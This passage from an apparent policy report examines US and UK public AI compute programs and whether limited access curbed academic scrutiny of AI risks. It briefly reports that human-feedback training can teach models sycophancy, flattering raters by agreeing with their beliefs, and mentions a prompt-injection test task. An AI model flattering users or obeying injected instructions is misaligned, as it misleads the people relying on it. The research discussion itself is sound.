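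Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now who also signed its response to the task force, made a broader argument about dependence in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021). She held that the celebrated progress in AI over the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to study modern AI needed those companies' resources, so the companies could influence what the public learned about AI and about their own business. She compared this with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, when researchers who dissented sometimes suffered for it.

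Her account of the science is too strong, because researchers also had to invent better model designs and training methods, some of which saved a great deal of compute. But the argument about dependence doesn't rely on that account. Researchers may hesitate to criticize a company that supplies their computing and might later hire their students, regardless of how the company gained its lead.

AI Now and Data & Society also doubted that more large-scale AI research would benefit the public, citing discrimination, the collection of personal data, and carbon emissions. They objected that the plan treated AI research as a technical subject, although lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done much of the work on AI's harms, usually without needing large computers. They suggested spending the money on scholarships, on fellowships to bring such people into federal agencies,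 and on giving affected communities a say in how AI systems were designed and used. They also wanted the task force to recommend a pause until it had solved the privacy problems of sharing government data. They believed that talk of a technological cold war with China helped companies resist regulation.

### Where the two sides part

The supporters conceded part of this. People from AI Now and Data & Society had attended a feedback session on the blueprint in August 2021, and Ho and colleagues discussed several of the same objections. They agreed that the cloud would not break up the industry's concentration of power, and called the cloud "neither a tool of antitrust nor a certification body for ethical algorithms". Congress could address those problems through other laws. The cloud would let more people examine large models for bias and privacy violations, and Ho and colleagues thought that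 noncommercial research might reduce some harms of commercial AI. Stanford HAI (2022) later supported reserving some of the resource for research on trustworthy AI.

The dispute over renting was partly about how much the program would spend. AI Now and Data & Society expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Amazon's cloud business alone took in about $62 billion in 2021. Contracts of that size would not have enriched the companies much, though Li's figure of up to $10 billion a year would have. The concern about dependence on the companies' tools is more serious, because even a cheap program could train thousands of students to use them.

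This is an argument for public ownership as much as against the cloud. The critics were right about the danger of renting, but they were too pessimistic in thinking that public ownership would be unrealistic for some time. Nine months later, BigScience finished training BLOOM on a French government supercomputer. BigScience still depended on companies for chips and software, but less than if it had rented from a cloud company. A publicly owned US machine could have reduced dependence in the same way, and the cost studies suggest it would have been cheaper than renting.

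A publicly owned machine would not have satisfied the critics, because they also disagreed with the supporters about whether the country needed more research of this kind. Ho and colleagues assumed that the United States should stay ahead in AI and that this required wider access to compute and data. AI Now and Data & Society wanted the public to decide first whether to develop such systems. Giving academics some computers would add little to the harm, and might reveal more of it, if companies were going to build large models anyway. But if regulation could still have slowed the companies down, a large public program would have given universities a stake in continuing the AI race.

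The evidence of harm gives some support to each side. The AI Now response cited Abid and colleagues' study of GPT-3's bias against Muslims, which depended on OpenAI's permission but needed only a few dollars' worth of API calls. A public resource would have helped with studies that require retraining a model, which need much more computing, but it would not have given anyone GPT-3's weights.

If the plan allowed only academics who led research projects to apply, the community groups and independent critics whom AI Now wanted to support would have had to find an academic partner or wait for the rules to change. Sarah Myers West, who also signed the response, was still skeptical after NSF launched a pilot of the resource in early 2024, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

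## The National AI Research Resource Task Force and what followed

The White House and NSF launched the Task Force on 10 June 2021, five months after Congress had ordered it. Its 12 members included Fei-Fei Li, Oren Etzioni, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). They held 11 public meetings and published an interim report in May 2022. The Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023) concluded that a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable. Most of the report is a plan for building it.

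The Task Force heard from some of the skeptics. Data & Society's founder, danah boyd, spoke at a meeting on privacy and civil rights, and members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. The Task Force still wanted Congress to fund the resource as soon as possible, without the pause that the two institutes had asked for. Few members of the public took part. A listening session scheduled for two hours in June 2022 ended after 55 minutes, and only eight people spoke.

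### Who could use it

The Task Force wanted to admit more people than Stanford's blueprint had proposed. Researchers, teachers and students could apply if they worked in the United States for a university or college, a nonprofit, a government agency, or a small business that had won a federal research grant. Other companies could get limited access for research in the public interest. Advocacy groups with nonprofit status could apply in their own names, which met one of the critics' concerns. Such a group would still have needed someone who could use a GPU cluster, though the Task Force planned training and a help desk.

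Researchers could get computing time through credits that a funding agency attached to a research grant, up to a limit for each agency, or by applying to NAIRR directly. Staff would decide within two weeks on small requests, worth about $1,000 or enough for one class for a semester. Expert panels would meet every quarter to review larger requests, which would need a full proposal and an estimate of the computing required. The director could give out another 5 to 10 percent of the resources for urgent work, such as research on a new epidemic.

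### How it would run

The plan divided the work among several bodies:

| Body | Who would belong to it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Senior officials from agencies that fund AI research | Set the strategy and choose the providers |
| Program Management Office | 8 to 10 federal staff, based at NSF | Hire and supervise the operating entity |
| Operating entity | An independent organization outside government | Run the website, allocate computing and help users |
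| Resource providers | At least 18 universities, national laboratories and companies | Own and run the computers and datasets |
| Advisory boards | Outside experts and users | Advise on science, technology, ethics and users' needs |

The Task Force described this as a federated system, in which owners would keep their machines but users would reach them all through one website with one login. It preferred several agencies to one because a single agency would probably favor its own mission, but this made the chain of command complicated. The interim report had also included a board of directors, which the members dropped when they realized that two supervisors could give the operating entity conflicting orders. Providers could include both public supercomputer centers and commercial clouds, which accommodated both sides of the argument over renting.

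NAIRR would have at least two zones with different security rules. NAIRR-Open would be for ordinary research and teaching, where easy access mattered most. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material such as medical records, and only approved people working on approved projects could use it. The Task Force expected the open zone to start first because the legal questions about sensitive data would take longer to resolve.

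All users would take yearly training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An Ethics Advisory Board would help the operating entity write criteria for judging research proposals and datasets, and would handle complaints. Staff would quarantine datasets with legal or discriminatory problems, but keep an archive of retired ones so researchers could study their faults. The board could only advise, and the operating entity had yet to write the criteria, so it is hard to tell how strict the review would have been. The Task Force's draft bill was firmer, requiring a review process for applications and audits of the research itself. These would cover privacy, ethics and the safety of AI systems built with NAIRR.

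### The budget

The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

| Purpose | Cost over six years |
|---|---|
| Resource providers | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $30 million |

The items add up to $2.65 billion. Every two years, agencies would invest $750 million in a new group of providers that would serve for six years. Three groups would be running by the fifth year, and after that each new group would replace the oldest. This schedule was meant to address the complaint that a public supercomputer would be obsolete within a few years. But the provider money would go to many agencies, and each would have to request its share from Congress, so NAIRR could shrink if some of them lost interest.

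To estimate the cost, the members took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and raised it to allow for requests the agency could not meet. The result was about $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would support some 42,000 people, yet the Task Force hoped to give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a server with four GPUs. At the $2.94 an hour that Lohn and Musser quote for renting an A100, that much computing would cost about $1.8 billion a year, nearly five times the yearly budget for providers. The goal was not impossible, since owning machines is cheaper than renting them and the estimate left out falling GPU prices, but it does look optimistic.

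### Many users or a few very large models

The Task Force distinguished between capacity, the ability to support many users, and capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. The same machines can provide either, but not both at the same time.

The Task Force's first capacity goal was 48 to 60 million hours a year on four-GPU servers, and it wanted about three times as much by the end of the second year. The initial amount would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. It could instead give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams work on problems the size of GPT-3, with about 2.5 million GPU-hours per team. BigScience trained BLOOM in 1.08 million GPU-hours on A100s, so this would have left plenty for trial runs. But 2.5 million hours is also almost exactly the 288 years that Narayanan and colleagues estimated for training GPT-3 on one V100, so the Task Force may have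 assumed the older chip.

The Task Force wanted NAIRR to have at least one supercomputer that could train models with 1 trillion parameters. That was nearly twice the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was the largest dense model with a published size in 2022. Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced larger, sparse models in 2021, with 1.6 trillion and 1.75 trillion parameters.

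A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how powerful a machine is needed to train it, because the work also depends on the amount of training text. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB of GPU memory, not counting intermediate results. Two hundred A100s have that much memory, but they could take anywhere from two years to more than a century to train the model. The table shows why, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the speed Meta reached with OPT-175B.

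| Model | Training text | Training compute | Four-GPU server-hours | Share of NAIRR's first yearly goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 150,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 850,000 | About 2% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 57 million | About 100% |

The last row follows DeepMind's 2022 advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training one model that way would have used the whole year's computing for 50,000 people. With as little text as GPT-3 had, training would have fit within the computing budget, but the model would have been badly undertrained for its size. Newer chips do more work per hour, but someone would still have had to choose between one enormous model and thousands of ordinary projects.

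A trillion parameters is no longer beyond the frontier. Meta's downloadable Muse Spark Open already has 816 billion, but it is sparse, so compute is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the figure in the last row of the table and nearly 300 times the figure in the row above it.

### Safety, auditing and testing

Trustworthy AI was one of the plan's four goals, along with innovation, capacity and diversity of talent. The Task Force expected that wider access would help with AI auditing, testing and evaluation, bias mitigation and safety. It also wanted advocacy groups to be able to study how AI affects society. The 2020 bill had contained nothing similar.

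The plan's practical arrangements did much less for safety research. Neither of its budget tables has a line for safety or auditing, although Stanford HAI had supported reserving part of the resource for research on trustworthy AI. The Task Force wanted NAIRR to connect researchers to testbeds, which are simulated or real environments for trying out AI systems, but it meant them for early-stage research and not for "validating commercial products". A researcher who wanted to test a company's chatbot would have had computers and perhaps a good method, but no access to the chatbot.

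The members also suggested ways to measure progress toward trustworthy AI, such as the number of software tools that researchers developed for it, the number of papers on AI ethics, and spending on ethics training. They wanted the operating entity to report the percentage of computing time that went to environmental research. They did not suggest the same for safety research, although that figure would have shown fairly directly whether people were using the resource for it.

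### GovAI's proposal for access to trained models

Heim and Anderljung's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (June 2022) urged the Task Force to offer trained models as well as computers and data. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group in Oxford. They expected companies to offer their best models mostly through APIs, for much the same reasons OpenAI had given in 2020.

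NAIRR would therefore provide structured access by hosting some models itself and connecting researchers to others on companies' computers. Researchers could spend their NAIRR budgets on either. Even small allocations would have been useful for scrutinizing models. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that the study of GPT-3's anti-Muslim bias cost $24, so one of the Task Force's small grants of about $1,000 would have paid for roughly 40 such studies.

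Heim and Anderljung thought some companies might offer their models because customers would trust safety claims more if outsiders had checked them. NAIRR could also pay companies for access and promise strong protection against theft. It could expect anyone who trained a model on its computers to share it through the API, and the government could require agencies to open their most consequential models to outside study. The last two ideas were the most practical because they did not depend on the companies' goodwill, but they would not have given researchers access to GPT-3 or PaLM.

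Heim and Anderljung also wanted closer review of projects that received more compute. People with small allocations would describe their plans, accept a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. The largest projects might have to follow the government's risk management framework for AI and undergo outside audits or red-team exercises, in which testers look for ways to make a system do harm. Their developers might also release a model to a few dozen researchers first and pay them for any flaws they found.

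They chose compute as the trigger because more compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more good or harm. Reviewers can also estimate compute fairly well in advance, while the uses of a general model are hard to predict. But one of their own examples, a drug-discovery program that someone could repurpose to design toxic substances, may need far less compute than a large language model, so the rule could miss it. They suggested lower thresholds in some fields and stricter rules for risky uses such as biometric identification. Reviewers would then have to judge how dangerous each subject was, which a simple compute rule might have avoided.

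### How much of it the final plan adopted

The Task Force's plan did not include structured access to trained models. Users could download models from a shared collection without spending credits, and companies could contribute models in exchange for access to NAIRR. Users could spend credits on computer time, data "or other services", which might have included a company's API, but the Task Force did not arrange for this. This may be partly because Congress had defined the resource as computing, datasets, educational tools and user support, without mentioning models.

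The plan did, however, make open source the general rule for products developed with federal money, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data. It had no exception for models that someone might misuse, the problem structured access was meant to solve.

The two proposals were closer on how to review requests. The Task Force wanted a higher bar for larger ones, and its draft bill called for "increased scrutiny" depending on the value or type of resources. But the main additional requirements for larger applications were a fuller research proposal and an account of the applicant's funding, which help reviewers judge whether a project is worthwhile rather than whether it is dangerous. Under the plan, the separate ethics review did not become stricter for larger training runs. Funding agencies routinely scrutinize expensive requests more closely, so the overlap is weak evidence that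 GovAI's comments changed anything.

### The pilot and the CREATE AI Act

The Task Force had suggested a pilot that would use existing computers while the government built the full system. NSF launched one in January 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, some of them nonprofits. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* lists NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

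These partnerships gave companies the kind of role that AI Now and Data & Society had warned about. But the partnerships also had a possible advantage, because OpenAI could provide access to its models and a supercomputer center could not.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of people, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, which is compatible with NSF's total because it includes people who used the pilot for teaching. Neither source gives the number of projects on safety, so the totals don't show how much the pilot added to the study of AI's risks. The Task Force had wanted a public register of every project's questions and methods, which would make it possible to count the safety projects.

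The pilot was a small version of the plan, which had aimed to serve 50,000 people at the start. Supporters in Congress proposed the CREATE AI Act to make NAIRR permanent in law. The House Science Committee approved a first version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Sponsors including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a new version on 26 March 2025.

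The House Science Committee approved the new bill by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists a technology industry association and the US branch of an engineers' organization among its supporters. Senators had introduced their version on 29 April 2026, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026).

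The unanimous committee vote suggests that few legislators object to the idea, but the Act has not passed. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action. Passing the Act would not necessarily fund the resource. The Task Force's draft bill authorized $440 million a year for six years, but Congress would have had to approve the spending separately in its annual budgets.

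### The operations center and regional hubs

NSF went ahead without the Act. On 1 September 2026 it announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with TACC. The center, which fills the role of the operating entity the Task Force proposed, will coordinate the providers, build a single website for users, and offer training and support.

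Both institutions had taken part in the planning. Stanzione, who still runs TACC, was a member of the Task Force, and Frank Würthwein, who now directs the operations center, had briefed the group on governance in 2021. The two institutions were natural candidates because few American organizations have as much experience running large computers for outside researchers.

The award came about two and a half years later than the Task Force had planned and averages $7 million a year, compared with the $60 million or more that the plan allowed for the operating entity. In August 2026, NSF had also announced a $100 million program of regional hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will work together to give researchers more computing. The two commitments add up to about 5 percent of the Task Force's budget. The government also spends money on other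 computers and data programs that serve NAIRR users, but neither commitment is close to the $750 million that the Task Force wanted to invest in new resources every two years.

The goals have changed too. Bruch lists them as faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress in AI interpretability, security and trust. Diversity of talent, one of the original four goals, is missing. Interpretability is now named, which is encouraging for people who want to examine models. But most of the announcement is about using AI to advance other sciences, and it links the center to the Genesis Mission, a White House program for that purpose.

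Free computing is of limited use to research groups that cannot pay their staff. From April 2025, NSF terminated many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that the terminated grants included work on deepfake detection and other AI topics.

The center will provide AI models as well as computing and data, so NAIRR has moved some way toward what GovAI proposed in its comments four years earlier. How useful this is for scrutiny will depend on which models are available and whether researchers can examine their weights or only send them questions.

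### The British alternative

The British government spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which was built around two large machines, Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. That is more than NSF has committed to the operations center and hubs combined, though Britain is a much smaller country.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics that the government published in November 2026. London Economics called the speed of the setup "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects, about half the American pilot's total, though the two programs may count projects differently.

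Most users who answered a survey thought the benefits were worth the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of users said the computing had led to new innovations, products or services. These answers came from people who had received free computing, so they are less convincing than the figures on use. Salmon also reports results on innovation, skills and partnerships, but these do not show how much of the work examined the risks of AI.

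Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. This gives some support to the American Task Force's plan to buy new equipment every two years. The British government has promised more than £1 billion to expand Britain's AI research resource to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

The extra capacity may be needed soon. The two machines met demand during the period London Economics studied, but the consultants saw signs that this was ending, partly because a government venture fund had begun giving computing time to startups. Another government-commissioned study estimated that national facilities supply just under a third of the advanced computing that British academics use. That estimate may be too high, because the survey behind it probably overrepresented people who already used the national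 facilities.

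## Did restricted access limit academic scrutiny of risks?

When the British government reviewed the country's computing needs in 2022, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, warned it that the compute divide could leave large models with less scrutiny from outside experts. They suggested letting researchers test influential systems through a public API, including software that agencies use to spot tax fraud. Besiroglu and colleagues later set out the worry more fully. Their argument has four steps:

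1. Companies train most of the largest models.
2. Companies release less of their work than universities do.
3. Outsiders therefore test and criticize these models less.
4. Some risks go unnoticed as a result, or come to light late.

Based on counts of who built the largest models, companies almost certainly dominated by 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues also collected data on what companies release. They did not measure the effect on scrutiny or on undetected risks, but argued for it from reasoning and a few examples.

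### Whether companies release less

Besiroglu and colleagues reviewed 565 papers from the NeurIPS conferences of 2018 to 2021 and found 94 that presented a new machine-learning model, 69 of which came with public code. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other variables, to relate code release to the share of authors from industry, controlling for the year and the number of authors.

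The coefficient for industry authorship was −1.52, so the odds for an all-industry team are e^−1.52, or about 22 percent, of the odds for an all-academic team. Since 81.4 percent of all-academic teams released their code:

Odds for an academic team = 0.814 / 0.186 ≈ 4.4
Odds for an industry team = 4.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.96
Probability for an industry team = 0.96 / 1.96 ≈ 49 percent

The fall from 81 percent to 49 percent is about 32 percentage points. In their main text, Besiroglu and colleagues mistakenly describe industry-only teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, when the fall makes release 40 percent less likely.

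Companies probably did release code less often (p = 0.035), but the estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 94 papers. Given the standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 62 percentage points. Code release also became more common over the four years, so the field as a whole was not growing more secretive.

Outside researchers lacked model weights more than code. A laboratory that can't afford to run the training code for a GPT-3-scale model has little use for it, but could still use the weights without it. For the largest models, the record of which organizations announced which models is better evidence than the regression. By the end of 2021, companies had announced ten dense models with at least 100 billion parameters. Early the next year, Ganguli and colleagues reported that the largest language model anyone could freely download had 20 billion.

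It is less certain that universities would have released such models if they had built them. BigScience, EleutherAI and the Tsinghua team published their weights, but they had set out to make public models, so they are not typical. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academic laboratories may also hold back a model that people could misuse, because they fear how funders and colleagues would react. They also list reasons for companies to publish, such as impressing recruits and investors. Even so, a university has no product to protect, and I would be surprised if ten universities had kept all ten models private.

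### Whether smaller models could stand in

Secrecy mattered more because academics could not study some abilities in the small models they could download. Only the full-sized GPT-3 did three-digit addition well. Ganguli and colleagues give a similar example from Google's models for writing computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model roughly doubled in size, to 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

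Ganguli and colleagues also tested an ability that many people consider harmful in itself. They gave Anthropic's models short descriptions of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They did not think anyone should use a language model for this, but wanted to show that such an ability could appear without anyone intending it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used for the same purpose.

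The models became increasingly biased from about 12 billion parameters upward. When the description mentioned race, the largest model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for a Black defendant as for a white one. The ratio was 1.5 when the description left race out, and 1.92 for COMPAS. The model made this mistake less often than COMPAS for both groups, and the court data also contain errors. In early 2022, an outsider with the largest downloadable models could have seen at most the beginning of this trend.

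Ganguli and colleagues found that toxicity, by contrast, rose smoothly with model size, and DeepMind had seen much the same in Gopher. They present this as a danger of larger models, which it is, but researchers can also detect a smooth trend in small models. Someone who tested several sizes up to 6 billion parameters could have extrapolated the trend and made a fair guess about GPT-3's toxicity.

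Extrapolating trends from small models can also mislead. One winning task in the contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran tested prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains an instruction the model should not follow. Performance improved with size at first, then got worse in the largest models. A researcher limited to small models would have concluded that the problem was going away.

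Many findings from small models did apply to larger ones. Researchers studying GPT-2 and GPT-Neo found that larger models memorize more of their training text, and researchers later extracted such text from ChatGPT. EleutherAI's small models repeated popular misconceptions much as GPT-3 did. Most of McKenzie and colleagues' winning tasks showed the same decline in most families of models, across training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

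Small models were therefore reasonable for studying general tendencies, such as memorizing or imitating, but poorly suited to studying abilities that only large models have. People knew which findings carried over to large models only because someone with access to one had checked. McKenzie and colleagues had to ask Anthropic and DeepMind to do this. They obtained GPT-4 results on five of the tasks through private correspondence, without further details about the models involved.

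### A critique that needed no model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), was the best-known criticism of large language models from these years. It reviewed the risks of building ever larger models and contained no new experiments. Bender, a linguist, later praised Meta's openness about OPT, and Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning.

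Bender and colleagues devoted much of their argument to training data, relying on published descriptions of it. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and later filtered GPT-3's web pages to resemble that text. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Google had cleaned the dataset for one of its largest models by dropping every page that contained any of about 400 words, most related to sex. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this would also remove pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

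"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviewed existing research and needed no access from any company. However, GPT-3's training text was secret, and the paper's evidence on how models behaved came from researchers who had some access. Without that access, there would have been less to review. The paper cited McGuffie and Newhouse's use of GPT-3 to generate extremist text, which depended on OpenAI's academic program, and the extraction of personal details from GPT-2, which depended on the model's weights. It also cited a study that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data.

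Working without experiments also had a drawback. Bender and colleagues treated it as established, partly on theoretical grounds, that language models do not understand language, and the models have since done much that no one would expect of a "parrot". Their points about data and documentation have held up better.

Access alone might not have produced good scrutiny. Auditors usually measured toxicity with automated detectors, and a widely used one tended to give higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalized groups. Auditors also had to decide in advance which groups to check, and most started from the categories in American discrimination law, so even a researcher with all of GPT-3's weights could have missed a prejudice that matters mainly in India.

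### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru left Google in December 2020, after a dispute over this paper. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed an internal group for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google rejected her terms and ended her employment immediately.

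Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that reviewers found it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Kacholia told Gebru that parts of the email Gebru had sent to the group were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

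Gebru denied that she had resigned. "I had asked for simple conditions first," she wrote on Twitter, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. In her email to colleagues, she wrote that she had told Google's publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said she had received no written criticism, and that her manager was only allowed to read her a confidential document.

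Other employees disputed Dean's explanation. In an open letter, they wrote that a subject expert and Gebru's manager had approved the paper, according to VentureBeat (2020). They also wrote that 41 percent of Google's internal approvals came after the deadline, Vice reported. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

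The dispute over whether Gebru resigned is partly about wording, since she had offered, on certain conditions, to leave at a later date, and Google made her leave at once. Google's motive is harder to establish. Simonite could not find out who had decided to stop the paper or why, and Gebru had already clashed with managers over how the company treated women and Black employees. But both sides agree that Google told its researchers either to withdraw or to take their names off a paper that criticized a technology the company was selling.

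The effect is visible in the list of authors. Bender's (2021) lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit six collaborators, but the published paper lists only three besides her. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had copied confidential documents, and her lawyers said she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bender, who had tenure, published under her own name and told MIT Technology Review that the affair was "underscoring the value of academic freedom".

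Google had also asked some researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its work, according to Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company*. Nicholas Carlini, who led the work on extracting training data, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models. Simonite reports that the email described the changes as playing down the problems and removing references to Google's technology.

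Google's researchers still published a good deal of unflattering work, including Carlini's studies of memorization, but readers of a company paper can't tell what the company's lawyers removed. This uncertainty supports Besiroglu and colleagues' case for independent critics. It is a weaker argument for giving universities compute or model weights, because the researchers Google overruled already had both.

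Independence from companies was hard to find in universities too. Google and Microsoft had paid for conferences and hired many of the leading experts on AI's harms. Simonite reports that after Gebru left, Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, refused $60,000 of research money from Google because of how it had treated her team. Many academics could not easily have afforded to turn down such money.

### Other reasons for limited scrutiny

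Factors other than access also limited academic work on risks. Many researchers studied BERT, which was free to download, but the papers that Besiroglu and colleagues counted included attempts to improve or adapt it as well as to examine it. Bender and colleagues found that about 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and complained about how much effort researchers were putting into beating standard tests with it. Higher scores were easy to publish. Meta's examples of what people wanted to do with OPT-175B were also more about using the model than testing it for harm.

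*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) suggests that safety remained a minority interest in universities. It compares companies and universities using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The team used a language model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and divided credit for joint papers according to the number of authors from each institution.

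| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Citations of all papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

These percentages imply about 430 safety papers from the universities and 245 from the companies, so the universities published more work on safety, although it made up a smaller share of their research. But the companies' safety papers had far more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

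Some of the difference probably arises because "safety and reliability" includes methods for making a model follow instructions, which improve a product as well as making it safer. Papers about famous models also get cited more. But the data, if anything, understate the companies' lead in citations, because they omit OpenAI's main paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations. The six universities are among the richest and best connected in the country, so the comparison doesn't show what researchers elsewhere could do.

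Talent and engineering mattered as well. Respondents to CSET's 2022 survey had abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Heim and Anderljung noted that an NVIDIA server large enough to run BLOOM had cost more than $199,000 at launch and needed someone to operate it. They asked the British government to consider whether academics would do better with money they could spend as they chose, whether on computers, staff or data.

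These findings do not rule out an effect of restricted access. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2021 would have had good reason to avoid studying the risks of models she could not inspect, and after a few years of such choices, the field would appear to have little interest in those risks. The low share of safety papers could be partly a result of restricted access, and these studies cannot separate that effect from a lack of interest.

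### Whether scrutiny rose when weights became available

If restricted access had held scrutiny back, research on risks should have increased after Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 and BigScience released BLOOM in July. Stanford's HELM team then tested both models for bias and toxicity, and other researchers examined the internals of OPT-66B to see how it learned from examples. But nobody seems to have counted studies of risk before and after these releases. Such a count would be hard to interpret because interest in language models grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

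GPT-3 was available only through an API, yet it was the subject of many of the best-known studies of harm, including those on anti-Muslim bias, extremism, disinformation and false beliefs. Researchers wanted to study the model that people were using. EleutherAI's models received much less public attention, but researchers used them to study memorization because they needed the weights and training text. Outsiders did very little direct testing of PaLM and Gopher, which had no public API.

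API access was therefore enough to attract considerable criticism, while keeping a model fully closed prevented most of it. Releasing weights seems to have affected which questions academics could answer more than how many of them worked on risk. This judgment rests on a handful of models, and GPT-3's fame accounts for some of the difference in criticism.

### Questions that only developers could study

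Training on human feedback was perhaps the most important change in language models during 2022, and outsiders could not study it properly at full scale. Usually, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This can make the language model more helpful, but it can also teach it sycophancy, which means pleasing the raters, for example by agreeing with whatever they seem to believe.

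API users could look for sycophancy in a model's answers, but to show that human feedback had caused it, they would have needed the same model from before and after the training, and ideally the human ratings and the reward model trained on them. OpenAI and Anthropic had these for their own large models. McKenzie and colleagues could include a series of Anthropic models trained this way only because Anthropic, where some of the organizers worked, provided unreleased models for the contest. University researchers could have tried the method on a small model, but they would not have known whether the results would hold for a large one.

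Developers were also the only people who could see how customers used their models. CSET could measure how persuasive GPT-3's propaganda was, but not how many propagandists had tried using the model. That evidence was in OpenAI's records, so researchers would not have gained it from the release of the weights or from a national supercomputer.

This gap has lasted longer than the others. Strauss and colleagues report that in 2025 companies still withheld conversation records, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. They used keywords to search for papers on high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. Only four papers in the collection dealt with how companies moderate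 and filter their models' output.

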